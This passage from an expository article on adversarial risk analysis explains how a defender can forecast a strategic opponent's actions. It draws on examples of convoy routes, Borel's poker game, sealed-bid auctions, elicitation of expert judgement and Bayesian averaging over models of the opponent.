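Wang had no general proof in 2011 that the algorithm reaches the fixed point. Banks later gave a sufficient condition, which is that the attacks and routes can be ordered so that when she picks a higher route, higher attacks become more attractive to him, and when he picks a higher attack, higher routes become less attractive to her. Roughly, he wants to match her choice and she wants to avoid his. Banks says the condition holds in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

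The simplest example has two routes, one possible attack on each, and three possible sets of payoffs with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. At the fixed point, the attacker hits route 1 with probability 4/15 under the first set, never under the second and always under the third. The defender's forecast for route 1 is therefore 0.5 × 4/15 + 1/6 = 0.3, which the algorithm finds. In the Bayes Nash equilibrium, the average probability of an attack on route 1 is 0.301. If she replaces the payoffs with their averages and solves the resulting game, the probability is 0.302. These solutions differ in principle, but here the differences are so small that they would hardly matter to a convoy commander.

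In a larger example, the attacker can place a single bomb at one of six points. Every route passes points 3 and 6 and either point 1 or point 2, and some detour past points 4 and 5. The forecast probability of a bomb is about 0.43 at point 3, 0.32 at point 6, 0.12 at each of points 1 and 2, and almost zero on the detour, which the convoy has no reason to take. Points 3 and 6 are interchangeable, so their forecasts should be equal. They differ because the possible gains are whole numbers, which makes ties common, and every tie goes to the lower-numbered point. Computing time rose exponentially with the size of the network in Wang's tests.

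### What equilibrium play protects against

The defender who was sure about the hijackers had no reason of her own to randomise. Wang also analyses Émile Borel's betting game, a simple form of poker that shows the purpose of randomising.

Bart and Lisa each put in 1 unit and privately draw a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Bart either folds, losing his unit, or bets 2 more. If he bets, Lisa either folds or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher number wins. The minimax solution gives each player the best average result they can guarantee whatever the other does. In a zero-sum game like this one, it is also an equilibrium. Under this solution, Lisa calls with numbers above 0.5, while Bart always bets with numbers above 0.5 and bets half the time with lower ones. Bart loses an average of 0.25 units per game because he has to act first.

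Suppose Bart has noticed that Lisa calls only with numbers above 0.6. His best response is to bet every time, even with his worst numbers, because she folds so often. But if she finds out that he always bets, she should call with anything above 1/3. His average results are as follows.

| Bart's play | Lisa calls above 0.6 | Lisa calls above 0.5 | Lisa calls above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
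| Minimax | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Minimax play limits his expected loss to 0.25, whatever Lisa does. Always betting improves his expected result by 0.10 if his forecast of her play is right, but he loses more than 0.25 on average if she anticipates this correctly. Suppose Lisa is either cautious or fully informed about how he plays. If informed, she would call above 0.5 against minimax play and above 1/3 against constant betting. Always betting is therefore better than minimax play on average if the chance that she is informed is below 6/11.

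If Lisa calls above exactly 0.5, Bart's expected result is the same whether or not he bets with low numbers, as it was for the defender at 5/16. But his choice still matters, because if he never bets with low numbers and Lisa learns this, she should call only above 2/3, and he again loses 0.33 on average. If he bets with low numbers half the time, she cannot exploit his strategy.

Wang quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952 that a player would probably use minimax against an opponent they believed to be good, and would otherwise prefer to maximise expected gain. An ARA analyst can go further and include in the forecast the chance that the opponent discovers the defender's plans. A defender whose plans may leak should do this, since a forecast based only on the attacker's past behaviour would leave out that chance.

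Being predictable can also be an advantage. If the hijackers value staying at home at 20, a defender who openly puts marshals on every flight deters them and gets 80, compared with 77.5 in the simultaneous equilibrium.

### Risk-averse bidders

The auction examples so far assume that both bidders care only about average profit. Ejaz, Joe and Joshi (2021), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Auctions Using Mirror Equilibrium and Bayes Nash Equilibrium*, extended both kinds of equilibrium to risk-averse and risk-seeking bidders with different levels of wealth, and added a reserve price below which the seller will not sell. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* sets out, a bidder with wealth w who values the item at v and wins with a bid of b has utility

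w + (v − b)^a

and a losing bidder has utility w. Since w is the same either way, the bidder maximises (v − b)^a F(b), where F(b) is the probability of winning. An exponent a below 1 makes the bidder risk-averse. The exponent also depends on relative wealth, because Ejaz and colleagues assume that richer bidders are keener to avoid losing the item.

Suppose, for example, that both values are uniformly distributed between $0 and $100 and there is no reserve price. Risk-neutral bidders bid half their value in equilibrium. If a is 1/2 for both, they bid two-thirds of their value, so someone with a value of $90 bids $60 instead of $45.

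Ejaz, Joshi and Joe (2021) report in *Adversarial risk analysis for auctions using non-strategic play and level-k thinking* that experiments have consistently found people bidding more than the risk-neutral equilibrium. Risk aversion is one explanation, but people may also bid high to avoid the regret of narrowly missing a bargain. Ejaz and colleagues modelled regret with non-strategic and level-k opponents, not with mirroring.

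If Bonnie is risk-neutral, values the item at $90 and wrongly assumes Clyde is risk-neutral too, she bids $45 and expects to win 90% of the time. If Clyde actually bids two-thirds of his value, she wins only 67.5% of the time, and her expected profit is $30.38 instead of $40.50. Her best bid is still $45, but only because his bids are uniformly distributed in both cases.

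## Eliciting the inputs and averaging over the models

To forecast a strategic opponent's action, the defender starts by putting distributions on his utilities, his probabilities and, often, his forecast of her action. ARA analysts call her distribution over his utilities a random utility and her distribution over his probabilities a random probability.

### From distributions to a forecast

Suppose an attacker will bomb either a railway station or an airport, and the defender has one search team to send to either place. Both sides think an attack succeeds with probability 0.2 where the team is and 0.8 where it isn't. A success at the station is worth 50 to him. The defender is unsure of V, the value to him of a success at the airport, and of Q, his probability that she will send the team there. She thinks V is uniform between 40 and 100. She also thinks he expects her to favour the airport,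 so she makes Q uniform between 0.5 and 1. His expected utilities are

station: 50 × (0.2 + 0.6Q)

airport: V × (0.8 − 0.6Q)

As before, a computer draws many values of V and Q and solves his problem for each. Four draws might look like this.

| V | Q | Station | Airport | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 30.0 | Airport |
| 90 | 0.7 | 31.0 | 34.2 | Airport |
| 50 | 0.6 | 28.0 | 22.0 | Station |
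| 80 | 0.9 | 37.0 | 20.8 | Station |

Over many draws, the attacker chooses the airport about 26% of the time, and the defender uses this share as her forecast. If both attacks would hurt her equally, she should send the team to the station. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is less than half a percentage point, so any serious error comes from her distributions.

In this example, Q matters much more than V. If the defender narrows V to between 50 and 90, the forecast stays at 26%. If she instead makes Q uniform between 0 and 1, the forecast rises to 62%, and she should send the team to the airport.

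Q is also the hardest input to elicit. Ruggeri considers the attacker's utilities and his probabilities for outcomes easier, because the defender often knows his aims fairly well and the probabilities involve no strategy. Q depends on how the attacker thinks the defender reasons, and his past attacks reveal little about that. If he bombs the station, for example, he may care little about airports, or he may have expected her to be guarding an airport.

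The defender doesn't need Q if the attacker sees her defences before he chooses. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* (Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which he either attacks or does nothing. His utility is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, so the only unknown utility is u, the value of doing nothing. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is above u, which has a Beta(1, 2) distribution that favours low values. If she leaves the target undefended, his chance of success is between 0.5 and 1, and he attacks with probability 0.92. If she defends it, his chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.4, and he attacks with probability 0.43.

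### Where the distributions come from

If the defender thinks the attacker has much the same information as she does, she can start from her own estimate of a probability and add some uncertainty around it. For a mean m and variance v, Ríos Insua and colleagues use a Beta distribution with parameters

α = m(m(1 − m) − v)/v and β = (1 − m)(m(1 − m) − v)/v

A mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01 give Beta(12, 3). If two of the next five attempts succeed, she adds the two successes to α and the three failures to β, which gives Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.7. The update makes sense only if he has seen those attempts too, because the distribution describes his beliefs.

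To model his utilities, she can list what he cares about, such as casualties or publicity, and put a distribution on the weight he gives each. She cannot interview him, so Keeney proposed interviewing experts in his place. Wang and Bier ask experts only to rank his possible attacks, then look for a distribution of weights that would produce those rankings. They include an extra, unobserved attribute in case he cares about something nobody listed.

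Past behaviour and informants can also help. In *Auctions*, Bonnie can estimate what the book is worth to Clyde from appraisals and recent sales, and the fraction of that value he will bid from his record and things he has said. If she consults several experts, a simple average of their distributions is a reasonable default, according to the guidance Ruggeri reproduces from O'Hagan and colleagues. A well-run group discussion may do better, but one confident expert can dominate it.

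### Testing the decomposition

The alternative is to ask an expert directly how likely an attack is. The record of such judgements is poor. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of decisions in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that breaking the question into parts gives more precise answers. In their simulation, the variance of a directly elicited attack probability is 0.056, and the variance of the ARA estimate is only 0.000022. But the first figure describes how widely the probability could range when almost nothing is known about it, while the second is the sampling error of the simulation. The true probability under their assumptions is 2/3, and a share estimated from 10,000 draws has variance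 (2/3 × 1/3)/10,000, or 0.000022. More draws would reduce this variance further but give the defender no new information about the attacker.

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) report a more useful test. In April 2019 they asked 96 people in Spain whether, in the next 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated the probability of each event directly. They then estimated b, the lowest chance of success at which the decision-maker would act, and c, the decision-maker's actual chance of success.

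Gomez and colleagues combined b and c in four ways. Strict expected utility predicts action with certainty if c is above b and inaction if it is below. The ARA rule treats both numbers as uncertain and uses the probability that c is above b. The other two rules come from research on consumer choice and use c/(b + c) and e^c/(e^b + e^c). If b is 0.6 and c is 0.5, for example, strict expected utility gives a probability of action of 0, and the two consumer choice rules give 0.45 and 0.48.

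They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Strict expected utility did worse than the direct forecasts, and the other three rules did better. However, about half of the recombined forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This means that about half were on the wrong side of 50%, as would be expected from random guessing.

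Some of the improvement probably came about because the last rule cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it never produces a very bad forecast. A comparison with direct forecasts moved towards 50% would show how much the decomposition itself contributed. The test also covered only three events, and none of the three people was the participants' adversary.

The exercise did expose inconsistent thinking. About 30% of the direct forecasts conflicted with the same person's b and c, and 64% of participants had at least one such conflict. Most people kept their original forecast when asked again, but those who changed it improved their Brier score by about 0.05 on average. When Gomez and colleagues averaged the recombined forecasts of only the participants who were consistent on all three questions, the score was 0.194. A defender might therefore use the decomposition to select experts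 as well as to question them.

### Imprecise beliefs

Banks, Ríos and Ríos Insua have doubts about the precision their method requires, and in *Auctions* they call the research on eliciting probabilities "extensive and discouraging". Experts are overconfident, contradict themselves and change their answers when the wording changes. Bonnie may have no clear idea of how Clyde forecasts her bid, but Banks and his colleagues think she could consider about ten distinct possibilities, give each a probability and take the weighted sum. A more technical option, the Dirichlet process, spreads her belief over many distributions centred on a best guess.

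The stage at which she averages can matter a lot. In the earlier case, the book is worth $175 to Bonnie and $170 to Clyde, who bids $85 or $135 depending on which of two uniform distributions he assigns to her bid. Suppose she thinks the two distributions are equally likely. If she averages them before solving his problem, she predicts a single bid of about $118, which he wouldn't make under either belief. Bidding just above $118 would win half the time, for an average profit of about $28. If she solves his problem for each belief and then averages the results, she sees that bidding just above $85 would also win half the time, for an average profit of about $45.

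Ruggeri warns of the same mistake in games with uncertain payoffs, where some analysts replace each payoff with its average and solve the game once. An attacker acts on one set of values, so the defender should solve the attacker's problem separately for each set he might have.

The other remedy is sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see whether the decision changes. Ríos Insua and colleagues describe a computer user who can pay €150,000 for a safe connection, use a cheap and risky one, or protect the risky one with a €50,000 security key. They estimate that a criminal attacks with probability 0.66 without the key and 0.23 with it, and they recommend the key. By their figures, the key remains better than the safe connection until the probability of an attack on a protected user reaches about 0.79. So, unlike the defender with the search team, she doesn't need a very accurate forecast.

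Two distributions can also match everything an expert has said and still lead to different estimates. Ruggeri repeats James Berger's example of an expert whose median and quartiles fit both a normal distribution and a Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values more probability. After an observation of 2, the estimates are similar, at 1.37 with the normal and 1.27 with the Cauchy. After an observation of 4.5, they are 3.09 and 4.09. A defender would therefore notice the difference mainly when an attacker does something surprising.

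Banks and colleagues, citing examples by Ekin and colleagues (2019), see ARA solutions as robust. That robustness also depends on the defender's distributions being wide enough to include the truth.

### What the defender has to assess

The models differ in what she has to assess, beyond her own utilities and her own probabilities for outcomes.

| Opponent | What she assesses | Main advantage | Main risk |
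|---|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic | His likely action, from records or experts | Little work, and data can correct it | He starts responding to her defences |
| Level-k | His utilities, his probabilities and his forecast of her action, with more layers at higher levels | Fits people who reason only a step or two | She picks the wrong level or starting assumption |
| Equilibrium seeker | His utilities and probabilities, and those he attributes to her | His forecast of her action comes from the solution | He doesn't play an equilibrium, or there are several |
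| Mirroring | The same as for an equilibrium seeker, with forecasts that must be consistent on both sides | Needs neither common knowledge nor a level-0 assumption | Hard to compute, and she may misjudge what he believes |

With the equilibrium and mirroring models, the defender can calculate Q instead of guessing it. This helps if her opponent reasons as the model assumes, but otherwise she has replaced an uncertain input with one that is precise but wrong. When a game has several equilibria, Ruggeri recommends weighting them equally, in effect conceding that the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

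### Averaging over kinds of opponent

Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos deal with uncertainty about the kind of opponent by Bayesian model averaging. The defender gives each model M_i a prior probability P(M_i) and works out its forecast π_i(a). Her overall forecast is

π_D(a) = Σ_i P(M_i) π_i(a)

After seeing him take action a, she updates the probability of each model with Bayes' rule:

P(M_i | a) = P(M_i) π_i(a) / Σ_j P(M_j) π_j(a)

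A model gains probability if it assigned the observed action a higher probability than the other models did on average. For continuous actions such as bids, she uses probability densities in the second formula.

Suppose the book is worth $90 to Bonnie, and she thinks Clyde is equally likely to be the non-strategic bidder (with distribution p⁹) or the mirroring bidder from the earlier examples. In both cases his value is uniform between $0 and $200. Bonnie would bid $45 against the first and $55.33 against the second. Weighting the two equally, she bids about $51.60 and expects to win 47% of the time.

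| Bonnie's bid | Clyde is non-strategic | Clyde is mirroring | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.00 | $11.39 | $23.88 | $17.63 |
| $51.60 | $11.15 | $24.76 | $17.95 |
| $55.33 | $10.79 | $24.90 | $17.84 |

Averaging gains her very little here, because the two models lead to similar bids. It matters much more in cases like the earlier one, where Bonnie's best bid was either about $85 or $157.50.

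Suppose Clyde bids $60. The probability density of that bid, per $100, is 0.56 under the non-strategic model and 2.38 under mirroring, so the probability that he is mirroring rises from 50% to 2.38/(2.38 + 0.56), or about 81%. Bonnie would next bid about $54 for a similar book, with values drawn again. If Clyde had bid $80, the probability of mirroring would have fallen to zero, because he never bids more than $66.67 under that model.

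Huang and Golman (2024) combine models differently in *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory*. They took seven models of how people play games, including Nash equilibrium and two versions of level-k reasoning, and tested them on three sets of experiments in which a total of 361 people each played 12 or 20 different games once. A weighted average of the models predicted choices better than any single model in all three sets, though its lead over the best single model was not always statistically significant. That best model, in which a person alternately imagines the opponent's moves and her own until a preference builds up, received between 46% and 74% of the weight, and Nash equilibrium received none.

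Huang and Golman chose the weights to minimise prediction error, accounting for each model's accuracy and how similar its errors were to those of the other models. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one model on the list is right, and with enough data it usually puts nearly all the weight on one of them. Huang and Golman's weights can remain spread out, since several incomplete models may each capture something different. Their method also avoids counting similar models twice. A defender who gives equal prior weight to three versions of level-k reasoning and one equilibrium model has put 75% on level-k, perhaps without meaning to. But she could rarely copy their procedure, because it used each person's choices in the other games to predict the next one.

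### Missing models and changing opponents

The posterior probabilities measure each model's validity only relative to the other models on the list, though Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos describe them as a measure of validity. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, one model can look certain even when every model is wrong.

Suppose Clyde follows a Bayes Nash equilibrium in which both values are uniform between $0 and $200. He then bids half his value, and a third of his bids are above $66.67. The first such bid rules out mirroring, and Bonnie becomes certain that he is non-strategic. With a value of $90, she bids $45, which happens to be the best bid against the real Clyde too. But she expects to win 25% of the time and wins 45%. She could discover her mistake by comparing these two figures, but not by looking at the model probabilities.

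She can avoid ruling a model out too easily by allowing for mistakes. If she assumes that a mirroring Clyde makes a random bid between $0 and $200 on 5% of occasions, a bid of $80 would lower the probability of mirroring from 50% to about 4%. Three later bids of $60 would then raise it to 75%.

Some attackers may not fit any model in which people act on definite probabilities. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that hackers in an unfamiliar network face ambiguity, meaning that they cannot reliably estimate the odds. The defender uses a random probability to represent her uncertainty about the probability the attacker has in mind. If he has none in mind, she needs a different model of how he chooses, because widening the distribution still assumes that he has one.

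An opponent may also change his approach. After the $60 bid, Bonnie could allow a 20% chance that Clyde will choose afresh between the two approaches before the next auction, which would lower her probability that he uses mirroring from 81% to about 75%. Deception is harder to handle. Clyde might keep his bids below $66.67 in a few auctions for cheap items, so that Bonnie concludes he never bids higher, and then outbid her for something valuable. To forecast this, she would need a model of an opponent who knows that she is learning from him.

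*Adversarial Graph Traversal* models a convoy commander who updates her beliefs about an insurgent leader as she travels. She collects a payoff at each new intersection and incurs a cost for each road. At every step, the leader can cut the payoff at one neighbouring intersection by 30%. A Type 0 leader cuts the best one, while a Type 1 leader expects her to foresee this and usually cuts the second-best. She gives the probability that he is Type 0 a Beta(α, β) distribution. After each payoff, she calculates γ, the probability that he is Type 0 given what she has just seen, and updates the distribution to Beta(α + γ, β + 1 − γ).

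This rule updates her beliefs slowly. Suppose she starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees five payoffs in a row that are each twice as likely under Type 0. Her probability of Type 0 rises from 50% to only 67%. If she were sure that he never changed type, Bayes' rule would raise it to 97%. The slower rule suits an opponent who may switch types from one step to the next.

Banks and colleagues simulated 100 networks, each with 36 intersections. The average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an opponent raised the commander's reward by about 5 points when there was one and lowered it by nearly 5 when there wasn't. On these figures, she should allow for an opponent if she thinks the chance of having one is about 50% or higher. When there was an opponent, errors of 10% in either direction in her estimates of the average payoffs made almost no difference.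 But every simulated opponent was one of the two types she was considering, so the results do not show how she would do against another type.
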